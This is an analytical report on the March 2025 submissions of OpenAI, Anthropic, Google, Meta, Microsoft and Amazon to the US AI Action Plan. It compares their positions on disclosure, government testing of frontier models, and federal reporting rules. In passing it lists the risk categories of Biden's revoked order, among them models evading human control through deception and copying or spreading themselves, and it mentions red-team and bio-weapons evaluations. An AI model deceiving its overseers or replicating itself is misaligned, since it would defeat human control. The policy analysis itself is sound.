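# What frontier AI developers asked of the US AI Action Plan in 2025: transparency, testing, state laws and internal AI use

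## The White House's request for comments and who answered it

The White House published the AI Action Plan, the US government's policy plan for artificial intelligence, on 23 July 2025. While preparing it, officials invited public comment through a request for information (RFI), and more than 10,000 people and organisations sent written replies, called submissions. They included six large technology companies: OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

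These six companies matter more than most respondents because they include the frontier developers of the day, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The label fits some of them better than others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were competing for the lead in early 2025. Meta was a leading American supplier of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download. Microsoft and Amazon trained their own models, but Microsoft also had a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon had one in Anthropic. All six answered the same open question in the same few weeks, so their answers are easier to compare than the speeches and blog posts that companies publish when they choose.

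Much of the argument was about disclosure, which means giving information about a model or its development to somebody outside the company. The recipient matters, because a company can publish a long safety report and still resist giving documents to a regulator, or give a regulator documents that it resists publishing. Disclosure is mandated when a law or rule requires it. Another part of the argument was about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. If Congress preempts state rules on AI models, states can no longer enforce them.

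Internal use is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, whether or not it ever releases the model. The kind that most affects the pace of AI development is research automation, the use of AI systems to do AI research and engineering, such as writing training code or running experiments. A rule that takes effect when a product goes on sale will not cover any internal use.

### The reporting duty that Trump revoked

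Until January 2025, the federal government had the beginnings of a mandatory disclosure system for the largest AI models. President Biden had set it up on 30 October 2023 through Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). An executive order instructs federal agencies and can impose duties on private companies only where a statute already gives the government that power. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence.

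Section 4.2 of the order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require regular reports from any company that was developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and usable in many contexts, that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if the released product had safeguards.

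Nobody could apply such a definition before a model existed, so the order set computing thresholds to use until the Commerce Department wrote better criteria. The duty would apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them, with their location and total computing power.

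Commerce began with a one-off mandatory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing such models. It then proposed to make the reporting permanent. The proposed rule, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024, worked like this. Every quarter, a company that had carried out a training run above 10²⁶ operations, or planned one within six months, would notify BIS by email. A notice due on 15 April would therefore cover plans up to 15 October. BIS would send back questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm as much for seven quarters in a row before it could stop writing. The questions had to address at least four topics:

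- activities, under way or planned, related to training, developing or producing these models, including the security of the training process
- who owns and holds the model weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs), and how the company protects them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company did about the flaws
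- other information on the models' safety and reliability, "or activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security"

Biden's order contains everything on this list except the last item, which Commerce added. Until official testing guidance was available, the order asked for the results of red-team tests covering help with biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

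All of this disclosure was to the government, not the public. BIS promised to treat the reports as confidential business information under the Defense Production Act. It expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated that the work would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. If there were 15, that comes to about 330 hours each, or some eight weeks of one employee's time. The agency's estimate may well be low, but it is useful for judging claims by companies and officials that such duties are burdensome.

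The rule would have been triggered by a training run, not a release, so a developer that trained a very large model and used it only in-house would still have had to report the training, the weights and the red-team results. None of the four topics mentions internal use or research automation.

The rule's wording probably left room for questions about research automation, though no one had yet used it to ask them. If a company uses its current model to write code for the next one, that is, on a plain reading, an activity "related to" developing the next one. BIS could also have asked under the catch-all topic, and it reserved the right to go beyond the list. But BIS justified the rule by the needs of the defence industry. It cited whether enough models would be available to the industry, whether they were reliable, whether the weights were safe from attack, and what an adversary might do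 with them. Its reasons did not include how quickly AI might improve AI.

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110, before Commerce had made its quarterly reporting rule final. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) gives the AI order one line in a list of 78 revoked actions, and its stated reasons concern diversity programmes, the border and climate policy. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could in principle demand the same information again. None had by the middle of 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, some of that order's tasks resemble those in Biden's, but the oversight of advanced models that it expands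 is voluntary.

### The new order and the request

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave the presidential advisers for science and technology, for AI and crypto, and for national security 180 days to submit an action plan. It also directed them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify any actions that might hinder the new policy, which the agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind. This made the quarterly rule unlikely to be completed.

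The request for comments followed on 6 February 2025. The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) National Coordination Office, a federal office that coordinates computing research, collected the comments for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The notice, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), asked for the "highest priority policy actions" to include in the plan. It listed some twenty topics, including chips, data centres, energy, copyright, procurement and export controls, as well as "risks, regulation and governance", "technical and safety standards" and "model development". State law and internal AI use were not on the list, but respondents could raise any AI policy topic.

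The notice was less neutral than its list of topics. Its summary gave the plan two purposes, the second being to ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" did not hamper private AI innovation, and its background section described Biden's order as having hampered innovation in this way. Later in February, the White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) repeated the invitation, using the word "dominance". A company that wanted new reporting duties would have been asking officials who had just removed some and had said why. When a submission omits a subject, the company may have had no request to make about it, or may have thought the request not worth making to these officials.

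Replies were due by 11:59 p.m. on 15 March, could not exceed 15 pages, and had to state that they were fit for public release and contained no confidential business information. The government could reuse the contents without attribution. The ban on confidential material gave companies good reason not to describe in detail how they used their own models, but they could still address whether companies should report such use to the government, since a proposal of that kind would not reveal confidential information.

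Responding was voluntary, and replies had no legal force. The notice states that a response is not an offer the government can accept to form a contract, and promises only that officials will take comments "into consideration". In an ordinary rulemaking, an agency must address the significant comments it receives, and a court may strike down the rule if it does not. Here, OSTP could ignore every submission, and no company was bound by what it had written. The submissions are evidence of what companies chose to ask for publicly in March 2025, from a particular government.

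### Who replied, and when

Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* that the government had received over 8,000 replies by 25 March and released none of them. The White House (2025) later announced that OSTP had published over 10,000 comments, a release that a client alert on the legal news site Mondaq dates to 24 April. The official archive, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, gives the number as 10,068 after the removal of duplicates and off-topic replies, with a disclaimer that the comments do not represent the government's views.

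Anthropic published its submission on 6 March, and OpenAI and Google published theirs a week later, two days before the deadline for comments.

| Company | Date | Length | First public source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 March 2025 | 15 pages at most | the company |
| OpenAI | 13 March 2025 | more than a dozen pages | the company |
| Google | 13 March 2025 | more than a dozen pages | the company |
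| Meta | by the 15 March deadline | 15 pages at most | Platformer, from the company |
| Microsoft | by the 15 March deadline | 15 pages at most | the official archive |
| Amazon | by the 15 March deadline | 15 pages at most | trade press and the official archive |

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's … Request for Information* (2025) is dated on its first page, and OpenAI keeps its submission on its own website. The page counts for both come from *America crafts an AI action plan*, a column in the technology newsletter Platformer, written after a day or so of reading the submissions. For Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, the only firm date is the deadline. For companies without a page count, the maximum length is the 15-page limit.

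The full submissions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were public within days. Meta gave its submission to Platformer, which quoted parts of it. A later press summary, PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, covers Amazon along with Meta and Anthropic. Such a summary is decent evidence of what a company asked for but poor evidence of what it left out, because reporters have limited room and write about what is on the page. Claims that a company didn't mention a topic, which matter a good deal for internal AI use, are therefore safest for the companies that published their own text.

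xAI, the company that Elon Musk founded and that trains the Grok models, is the obvious name missing from the table. Whether it filed is uncertain. It does not appear among the technology companies in Lima-Strong's round-up, nor among the respondents that Just Security, a law and policy journal, named in its own survey of the submissions. But those lists were partial. Lima-Strong's does not include Meta either, and Meta had certainly filed. The absence of xAI from them is a weak reason to think that it stayed out, and nothing in the list of respondents supports a comparison between its views and those of the other six.

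The resulting plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, came out on 23 July 2025, one day after the 180-day deadline. It recommends actions for federal agencies, and the policy archive AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) classifies it as applying mainly to government and not to the private sector. It therefore placed no reporting duty on any developer.

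## What the companies asked for on disclosure

A company can say it favours transparency without specifying most of what it would have to do. The table therefore compares the six submissions on what the company would disclose, to whom, whether disclosure would be mandatory or voluntary, and at what point in a model's life it would happen. The Commerce Department's unfinished reporting rule specified all four, so it comes first in the table as a reference point.

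| | What | To whom | Duty or choice | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce's unfinished rule | training activities, protection of weights, red-team results | Commerce Department, in confidence | duty | every quarter, starting up to six months before a large training run |
| Anthropic | how companies develop, test and secure models | federal government | choice, with official encouragement | no time given |
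| Google (model cards) | model cards and technical reports | deployers and end users | choice | no time given |
| Google (documentation) | how models were trained, how humans can oversee them | deployers | as far as deployers need it to obey the law | no time given |
| OpenAI | AI risks and new capabilities | a federal office under Commerce | choice, with rewards | no time given |
| Meta | model weights | anyone | the developer's choice | at release |
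| Microsoft | no request in the press summary | | | |
| Amazon | no request in the press summary | | | |

The last column has the fewest entries. Commerce would have learned of a large model before the company trained it, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not propose when companies should disclose information. Google favours model cards, which companies normally publish when they release a model, so outsiders would learn little about a model that a company is still training or uses only internally.

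### Anthropic: encouragement without a duty

Of the six, Anthropic came closest to asking for more disclosure from developers in general. Anthropic (2025) called it "essential" that the administration find ways to encourage AI companies to share more about how they develop and test their models and protect them from theft. Anthropic expected the next few years to be pivotal, and it also wanted companies to agree on a common standard for this disclosure so that the federal government would have the information it needed during that time.

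Anthropic used the verb "encourage" twice in the passage and did not ask the administration to require anything. It named no agency to receive the information and proposed no form, deadline or penalty. The request comes after the recommendations, in the conclusion on the last of ten pages.

Anthropic was far more specific elsewhere in the document. It asked for 50 additional gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027. It wanted to lower the limit, then 1,700, on how many Nvidia H100 chips buyers in some countries could order without a US review. It also specified which Census Bureau surveys should ask about AI, including the American Time Use Survey, and what they should ask. It could have sketched a disclosure standard too if it had wanted to include one. Perhaps it thought these officials would not welcome one, or had not settled the details.

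A "common standard of information disclosure" could mean publication, but the benefit Anthropic gave was a better-informed federal government. Platformer's columnist, who notes that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, thought the company was using the language of national security to get its concerns about AI risk past the administration. The disclosure passage fits that reading because it gives companies' security practices the same weight as their testing, and a government worried about Chinese theft would clearly have a use for information about both.

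Anthropic did consider one general duty on developers, a duty to test. It wrote that if evidence showed that AI systems posed critical national security risks, developers "like Anthropic" should have to test for them. A reader could infer a duty to report as well, since requiring tests makes little sense if nobody sees the results, but Anthropic's submission doesn't state one. The testing duty also depends on evidence that the government would first have to gather.

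How strongly the government encourages disclosure depends on what it offers. Elsewhere in its submission, Anthropic proposed that the government write security measures into its purchasing requirements for AI systems that support federal work. The same approach would work for disclosure, since companies that want federal contracts will usually comply, but Anthropic did not propose it for that purpose.

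In its submission, Anthropic also asked for classified and unclassified channels through which AI companies and intelligence agencies could share information about cyber threats and malicious use of models, especially by foreign actors. These would resemble the centres that operators of critical infrastructure already use to share warnings about attacks. Anthropic also wanted the government to collect more data on how AI affects work and the economy. The government would learn from these measures how people use AI models, but very little about how a company had built or tested a particular model.

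### OpenAI: information in exchange for protection

OpenAI also offered the government information, but as part of an exchange. Its submission (Lehane, 2025) first proposes a partnership between government and industry that companies of any size could join on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The Commerce Department would oversee the partnership, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute, and companies would have a single "front door" to the federal government. Participants would keep the government informed about AI risks and about capabilities that could serve national interests.

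Under Lehane's proposal, participating companies would get classified intelligence on threats and an easier path to government contracts, including national security work. They would also face fewer barriers to internal work in national security fields and get relief from state rules on frontier models. The government would create "strong protections for any company information shared". Lehane gave less detail about what the government would get in return, describing it only as "learnings and access, where appropriate".

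That imbalance is the proposal's weak point as a disclosure scheme. If the reward is large and fixed while the contribution is vague, a company can qualify by sharing very little. An office that wanted more would have to threaten to expel the company, and officials might hesitate because expulsion would end its legal protection. A voluntary scheme also does nothing about a company that has found something alarming in its own model and would rather not discuss it. OpenAI could fairly reply that relief from state law is valuable enough to bring companies in, and that a scheme most developers join might give officials more information than a mandate that companies fight in court and answer as narrowly as they can. Whether that reply holds depends on the minimum a participant would have to share, which Lehane did not set.

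The submission's phrase "strong protections" could also mean several things. A weak version would be a government promise not to publish what companies told it, as BIS had promised under the Commerce rule. A much stronger version would bar officials from passing the information to other agencies or using it in an enforcement case, so a regulator who learned of a dangerous flaw in confidence might be unable to act on it.

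OpenAI's proposed scheme leaves out the public. The word "transparent" occurs twice in its submission, both times in the chapter on export controls, where OpenAI wanted the US to tell other countries clearly how they could qualify for more American chips. The omission is evidence of what OpenAI wanted from this government but little evidence of its own practice, since it already had a voluntary safety framework, as Anthropic later pointed out when it argued for a law.

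OpenAI accepted in principle that outside scrutiny of a product's security could be a condition of selling it to federal agencies, but for the risks of the model itself it proposed a partnership that a company could decline. Agencies can buy cloud software only after a security approval that, by Lehane's account, takes 12 to 18 months. He proposed a faster route for AI tools. A vendor might qualify with, among other things, an accreditation of its security controls and a recent penetration test (an attempt by outside experts to break in) "with all findings addressed".

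### Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

According to Platformer, Meta's submission was mostly about open-weight models, and it mainly argued that export controls on them would let Chinese companies such as DeepSeek set the world's AI standard. Openness for Meta means that anyone may download the model, and neither press account lists disclosure through reports or model cards among its requests.

Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders run it privately, test it as often as they like, study its internal workings and alter it, none of which a system card allows. But the weights do not show what data the developer trained the model on, which dangers it tested for, or which problems it found and chose to accept. The weights also become available only at release, so a company could publish the weights of every model it sells and still tell nobody about the one it is training.

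A year earlier, Meta (2024) had made the safety case for this to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, saying that an open approach produces "better, safer products". According to The Decoder's *Meta continues to advocate for open source AI*, Meta argued in a filing to the NTIA that closed models often only look secure because their flaws can go unnoticed for a long time, and that if somebody hacks one, only its developer has the information to limit the damage. Meta wanted a "spectrum of openness" on which each developer would choose its own place.

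Meta's argument borrows from ordinary software, where open code lets many people find a bug and a patch then fixes it. Patching works poorly for open-weight models, because a developer can publish a safer version but cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded, and an attacker will keep the old one. Platformer also points out that some researchers had used Meta's Llama models to build applications for the Chinese military, which Meta's submission does not mention. Even so, Meta's reasoning is awkward for any company that defends secrecy on security grounds, because it implies that secrecy hides flaws from the people who would fix them.

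The best evidence for Microsoft and Amazon is more limited. PYMNTS lists Microsoft's requests as computing and energy, access to public data, laws against deepfake fraud, and training for workers. It lists Amazon's as energy, international standards, workforce education, and the use of AI in federal agencies. Neither list includes a request on developer disclosure, but PYMNTS could easily have left one out of such a short summary.

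Microsoft and Amazon both disclose some information voluntarily. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) appeared on the OECD's website on 15 April 2025, a month after the deadline for comments. It answers a common questionnaire that the OECD invites AI organisations to complete, and the first question is how the organisation defines and classifies AI risks. Amazon's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* entry describes how the company shares findings through industry bodies, such as the Frontier Model Forum, and through groups that government agencies organise. This existing framework is close to the "common standard" that Anthropic wanted companies to reach. The answers are public, and the companies write them themselves.

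Such reporting is limited by what companies choose to leave out. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores developers on what they publish, and its *Amazon Transparency Report* gives Amazon zero for naming the main sources of usage data, meaning data from its own products and services, that it trains on. The entry says Amazon "does not disclose this information publicly". Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes its purpose as sharing how Microsoft governs AI. An account of a company's procedures is useful, but a customer deciding whether to trust a particular model needs that model's test results, and under a voluntary system the company decides whether to provide them.

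### Google's case against mandated disclosure

Only Google argued at any length about whether governments should compel disclosure. It first asked policymakers to consider urging the use of model cards and technical reports, which it called "already an industry norm", so that deployers and end users would receive relevant information. A deployer is a business that builds a developer's model into its own product, such as a hospital that runs a chatbot for patients.

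Google also accepted that if a government imposes legal duties on high-risk AI systems, developers should give deployers the information they need to comply, such as documentation of how the model was trained. It tied this to a division of liability in which the company with the most control over a step is responsible for that step, and the developer is not responsible for misuse by customers. A deployer might object that documentation written by the developer is a poor substitute for being able to examine the model.

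Then comes the request to oppose mandates. It sits in Google's chapter on international policy, among complaints about foreign trade barriers, and Google's blog post summarising the submission leaves it out. The wording is narrower than a rejection of all mandates. Google asked the US government to oppose mandated disclosures "that require divulging trade secrets" or that have either of two other bad effects. The argument runs as follows:

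1. Some mandates would force companies to give up trade secrets.
2. Some would let competitors duplicate products.
3. Some would compromise national security, because they would show adversaries how to get around a model's protections.
4. Overly broad requirements, such as those the EU was considering, harm security and innovation and bring little public benefit.

Google therefore wanted Washington to oppose such rules at home and abroad. It did not say which mandates, if any, it would accept. It also did not distinguish public reports from reports that only a government office can read, though the strength of its argument depends mostly on that difference.

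The law protects a trade secret only while its owner keeps it secret, so publication ends that protection permanently. If a public mandate covered a company's training recipe or exact mix of training data, the company would lose something valuable that no later policy change could restore. But much of a safety report does not reveal such secrets. For example, the finding that a model gives no useful help with nerve agents does not tell a rival how to build the model, and a rule can let companies redact passages that would. The risk to trade secrets is therefore a good reason to limit what a public mandate covers, but a much weaker argument against confidential reporting. Under the Commerce rule, for instance, a trade secret would have kept its protection after filing. OpenAI's proposal also assumes that a federal office can keep a secret, since "strong protections" for shared information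 are useful only if it can.

The commercial worry about disclosure is that rivals could copy a company's models, and Google raised a similar concern outside AI regulation. In its passage on patents, it complained that wrongly granted ones expose "highly sensitive technical information to discovery", the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must show the other its documents. To duplicate a model, a rival would need the weights, or else the code and a detailed account of the method. A summary of test results contains far less, though a competitor would learn from it what is achievable and perhaps how much computing it takes. Google's own offer to deployers weakens the broad claim that disclosure enables copying, because documentation of how a model was trained would go to many customers, some of them building AI products themselves. Google presumably relies on contracts to keep that documentation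 private, and a confidential filing with a government agency would reach far fewer people.

Whether disclosure gives attackers a roadmap depends almost entirely on the level of detail. If a company had to publish the exact prompts that defeated its safeguards, criminals would quickly copy them. Publishing that testers tried, and roughly how the model did, is less risky. Anthropic's submission, for example, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support aspects of biological weapons development, and cites the public system card. The government could use that warning, and it contains nothing that helps anyone make a weapon. Anthropic also told the government, in a document cleared for publication, that DeepSeek's R1 model had answered most questions about biological weapons even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. That statement comes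 closer to a roadmap, because would-be attackers could learn from it which model to download, but Anthropic evidently thought the warning was worth the risk.

A confidential report removes most of this danger but creates a smaller one, because the Commerce rule would have gathered every company's red-team results and details of its weight protections in one office. A hacker who broke in would have learned the weak points of every leading American model. This is the strongest remaining part of Google's case against reporting to government, and a reason to protect the collection well and leave out the most dangerous details. Google discusses neither precaution in its text, and elsewhere it recommends "secure data-sharing" between government and industry on the most capable systems.

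Google offered no evidence for its remaining claim, that overly broad disclosure requirements have little public benefit. The claim is also hard to dispute as worded, because an "overly broad" requirement by definition asks for more than it is worth. Under the EU's AI Act, presumably the law Google had in mind, regulators can ask the developer of a general-purpose model for technical documentation, and the developer must also publish a summary of the content it used for training. An objection to the published summary does not carry over to the documentation given to regulators.

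By praising model cards, Google concedes that disclosure has some benefit, so the dispute is over what a legal requirement would add. If every developer already publishes a full and honest card, a law would add little, but it would also impose little burden. If some publish late or omit bad results, a law would add much more, and the phrase "industry norm" was too generous. Google therefore cannot easily claim both that publishing cards is the norm and that requiring them would be a heavy burden. It did not argue that a legal minimum tends to become a maximum, with lawyers writing cards that contain only what the statute lists, though that would be a serious objection to a badly drafted law.

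A confidential report benefits the public less directly, because the public has to rely on officials to read it and act. The reporting burden is easier to estimate. Even at ten times BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year, it would be small compared with the cost of training the models. Google might reasonably fear that the requirements will grow, since an agency with a catch-all topic like the one in the Commerce rule can keep adding questions. The agency could also change its mind about secrecy under a new administration. Congress could limit the agency's discretion on both points by statute.

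Google was somewhat more receptive to another kind of disclosure, labelling AI-generated images and other media. It wanted the government to support shared standards for marking such content, including its own watermark, SynthID, but warned that a determined person can remove a mark. Viewers can learn from such a label where a picture came from, but not how the developer built or tested the model that made it.

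### The Action Plan and Anthropic's transparency proposal

The Action Plan included no reporting requirement, as opponents of mandated disclosure had wanted. Judging by Anthropic's statement, released the same day, the closest the plan came to one was affirming the work of CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, in evaluating frontier models for national security problems. It also backed research on understanding and controlling what happens inside a model. The plan favoured less regulation, calling for a new request for information to identify federal rules that impede AI innovation. Amazon welcomed the plan and put energy and data centres first among the country's needs.

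Anthropic liked most of the plan too, and said many of the recommendations reflected its own submission. But on disclosure, it "would have liked to see the report do more". It called transparency standards a crucial next step, along with strict export controls, and pointed to a frontier model transparency framework it had proposed earlier in July.

Anthropic's statement that day proposed requiring "leading AI model developers" to report publicly on their safety testing and their assessments of what their models can do, and to meet basic standards for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic preferred a single national standard set by the federal government. If Washington failed to act, it wanted states to be free to pass such laws, as California did that September with SB 53. The statement names no enforcing agency or penalty. Anthropic wanted the standards to be "publicly-verifiable", which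 suggests that it expected outside readers to help check compliance.

Anthropic changed its position on two of the four questions in four and a half months. In March it wanted the government to encourage disclosure to officials, and in July it wanted mandatory disclosure to the public. Anthropic may have asked for less while officials were still choosing what to put in the plan and for more once they had chosen. Alternatively, it may have spent those months working out a proposal it had only hinted at in March. The idea of a legal duty was not new to the company, since the March submission cites an earlier Anthropic post, *The case for targeted regulation*, in a footnote to its sentence on mandatory testing.

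The objections to the proposal are mostly the ones Google set out in March, but they are somewhat weaker against this version. A report on safety tests reveals fewer secrets than a report on training methods and does little to help a rival copy the product. The objection that disclosure could give adversaries a roadmap still applies to the more detailed findings, and any law would have to let companies withhold those. OpenAI's position is further from the proposal, because its scheme was "purely voluntary" and the public would have learned nothing from it.

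In response to the charge that such rules slow innovation, Anthropic noted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic itself had already adopted voluntary safety frameworks. It added that it had launched Claude Opus 4 with a stricter level of protection against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. It took this as proof that strong safety measures help companies build better systems. These examples do not prove that. The Opus 4 launch shows that one developer could afford to add safeguards to one model and still release it. A company with less money, or one that releases its model as open weights, might find the same rule more expensive.

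A critic who wants stronger rules could use the same facts against the proposal. If the leading developers already have frameworks, a law requiring frameworks would change little about their conduct. It would affect companies that have none, and would affect the leaders only if one of them later wanted to drop its framework. The law would still have some value, because a company can abandon a voluntary policy whenever it wants.

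Members of the public can check that a developer has posted a report, but verifying its contents is harder. They can sometimes catch a contradiction, when a released model does something the report said it would not. They cannot repeat a biological weapons test on a closed model, because they have neither the weights nor the test questions, which would be unwise to publish. For the most dangerous capabilities, readers therefore have to take the developer's word unless someone with access to the model has checked the results.

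## What they asked for on government testing of models

In March 2025 the US government had one office for testing frontier models, the AI Safety Institute, which was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The institute could not require companies to provide their models and relied on agreements with them, which OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in 2024. As the companies were filing their submissions, Platformer described the institute as "currently being gutted".

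Companies and officials used "testing" for different arrangements. In self-testing, a developer tests its own model and decides alone what to do about the results. In testing by agreement, government experts examine a model with the company's permission. In required testing, the law makes a government test a condition of selling or running the model. A law could also order companies to test their own models without making release depend on the result. This weaker duty is the only legal testing requirement that any of the six is known to have raised.

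Every specific request on record was for testing by agreement. All six companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit that works on the most serious risks of frontier models. Its *FMF Response* (2025) also asked for testing by agreement.

| | Who picks the models | Before release? | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | government, from "any powerful AI system" | no time fixed; deployed systems included | no consequence for the model, but the evidence could justify a law requiring tests |
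| OpenAI | the company, by taking part; government for foreign models | no time fixed | help in reducing the risk |
| Google | no one named; covers models with abilities critical to national security | implied for foreign markets | none given |
| Frontier Model Forum | the company, by volunteering | before and after | none given |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | no testing request in press accounts | | |

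In each of these designs, a developer whose model did badly in testing would have decided for itself what to do next. An office that tests by agreement can warn the company and advise other agencies not to buy the model, but it cannot hold up a release without a statute, and no company asked for one. Companies have a fair reason to resist such a power while the tests are immature. A chemistry test might rate a model as dangerous because it recites a textbook, and blocking its release would do harm without improving safety. The Forum called the science of AI security and safety "still nascent". But if the tests are that poor, a company's own finding that its model is safe also deserves little trust.

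### Anthropic: evidence first, then perhaps a duty

Anthropic made testing its first recommendation. It wanted the administration to keep the institute and build on the agreements already signed. Under its proposal, NIST, together with the intelligence agencies and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, would work with developers to create national security evaluations, and would write a protocol for applying them systematically. Anthropic said the government would also need classified computing and a team that understood both weapons and AI.

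The request for classified computing arose because some tests contain secrets. Testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon requires secret questions and answers, which a tester cannot send to a company's ordinary servers. The model has to run on classified computers instead, so its developer must trust the government with a copy that foreign spies would like to steal.

One of Anthropic's two pieces of evidence was that its own tests had found an improvement in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ability to support parts of biological weapons development. It said that voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes had validated the finding. That claim supports testing by agreement, but it is hard to check because the footnote on the exercises cites the announcement of an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it evidently judged the risk acceptable.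 The case also shows the limit of voluntary testing, because neither institute could have overruled that decision.

The other piece of evidence was DeepSeek's R1, which had answered most questions about biological weapons. Anthropic conceded that R1 "does not demonstrate direct national security-relevant capabilities". Its evidence concerned the model's willingness to answer, and a model that answers every question badly is less dangerous than one that refuses most and answers a few well. R1 does support the request in another way, because anyone can download it. The government needed only people and computers to test it, not an agreement with DeepSeek.

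Anthropic's conditional duty to test depends on the government first building this capacity and using it to gather evidence. But Anthropic also expected AI that matched Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines to arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027. If it arrived in late 2026, the government would have had less than two years to rebuild an office, run the tests and pass a law. Anthropic could answer that a law written without evidence would make companies test for the wrong things, and that this Congress would not have passed one anyway. The trigger for the duty is a weaker point, because Anthropic had already called its own results "concerning" but did not say how much worse they would have to be to count as "critical".

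### OpenAI's secure premises and Google's "home government"

OpenAI's proposed partnership, with its single "front door" at Commerce, would include a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and testing facilities on the secure premises of federal agencies. As in Anthropic's plan, models would be brought to where the government keeps its secret information. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI wanted participation to be optional throughout. Lehane did not say whether a company that joined would have to submit every model or could withhold its most worrying one.

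The office would also compare American AI with that of rivals, check foreign models for back doors, and coordinate technical standards for evaluating frontier models and protecting them against misuse. Companies that took part would get tools and classified intelligence, which could help them fix a model that performed badly in testing. OpenAI wanted these companies to get legal protection in return for taking part, and did not mention any requirement for how their models performed.

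Google wanted the government to maintain its ability to evaluate frontier models in areas where the government has unique expertise, such as weapons and cyberattacks. It also wanted Commerce and NIST to create voluntary evaluations, write guidelines for companies' scaling and security policies, and help a private evaluation industry grow. Google objected to "duplicative pre-deployment testing" as a condition of entering foreign markets, and said governments should generally not place regulatory checkpoints on model development.

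Google's most original proposal was "test once, run everywhere". A company whose model had abilities critical to national security would work with its "home government" on narrow and scientifically rigorous assessments. Other countries would accept these assessments and let the model into their markets without testing it again.

There is a good case for this, because each additional government that tests an unreleased model needs some access to it, which creates another place it could leak from, and few governments know enough about nuclear weapons to test whether a model could help build them. But other countries would have to trust American officials to judge American companies fairly, at a time when American dominance in AI was official US policy. Google proposed to work out the standards with "aligned countries", so the US would not have to accept China's assessment of DeepSeek's models.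 The norm would therefore not cover the Chinese models that the companies repeatedly warned about.

The plan could also make "voluntary" testing mandatory in effect for American companies that want to sell abroad, if foreign governments admitted only models that had been assessed by their home government. Google's wording could be read more weakly, as requiring only that a company "demonstrate collaboration" with its government. A certificate of collaboration would show that a test took place, but a foreign regulator would reasonably want to know the results.

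### The joint response, and the three quieter companies

The Frontier Model Forum was the clearest about when testing should happen, supporting programmes for "voluntary pre- and post-deployment evaluations by government experts". It wanted test facilities at places such as Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons. It argued that the government has expertise and intelligence on such weapons that nobody else has. It also wanted the US government to work more closely with Britain's AI Security Institute and similar bodies abroad.

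The Forum's text is the best evidence that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon supported government testing in March 2025. It is rather weak evidence, because a trade body usually settles on wording that no member objects to, and a member may accept a line it would never have written. PYMNTS reports no testing request from any of the three companies. The closest is Amazon's call for international standards.

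Meta had shown more interest a year earlier, when it asked the government to keep working, through NIST and other agencies, on common standards for risk assessments, benchmarks and evaluations. Shared benchmarks mostly help companies test their own models, though a government could use them too. According to Platformer, Meta's March 2025 submission did not contain the word "safety". The timing of a test matters more for Meta than for the other five companies because Meta cannot recall published weights. After release, the government can use a test to inform the public about the severity of a problem, but can do little to fix it.

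### From the Action Plan to CAISI's agreements

The Action Plan of July 2025 gave the companies much of what they had asked for. The government had kept the AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. The plan put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier systems for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers", according to the text in AGORA. It also called for CAISI to look for back doors in adversaries' models and for federal agencies to recruit leading AI researchers.

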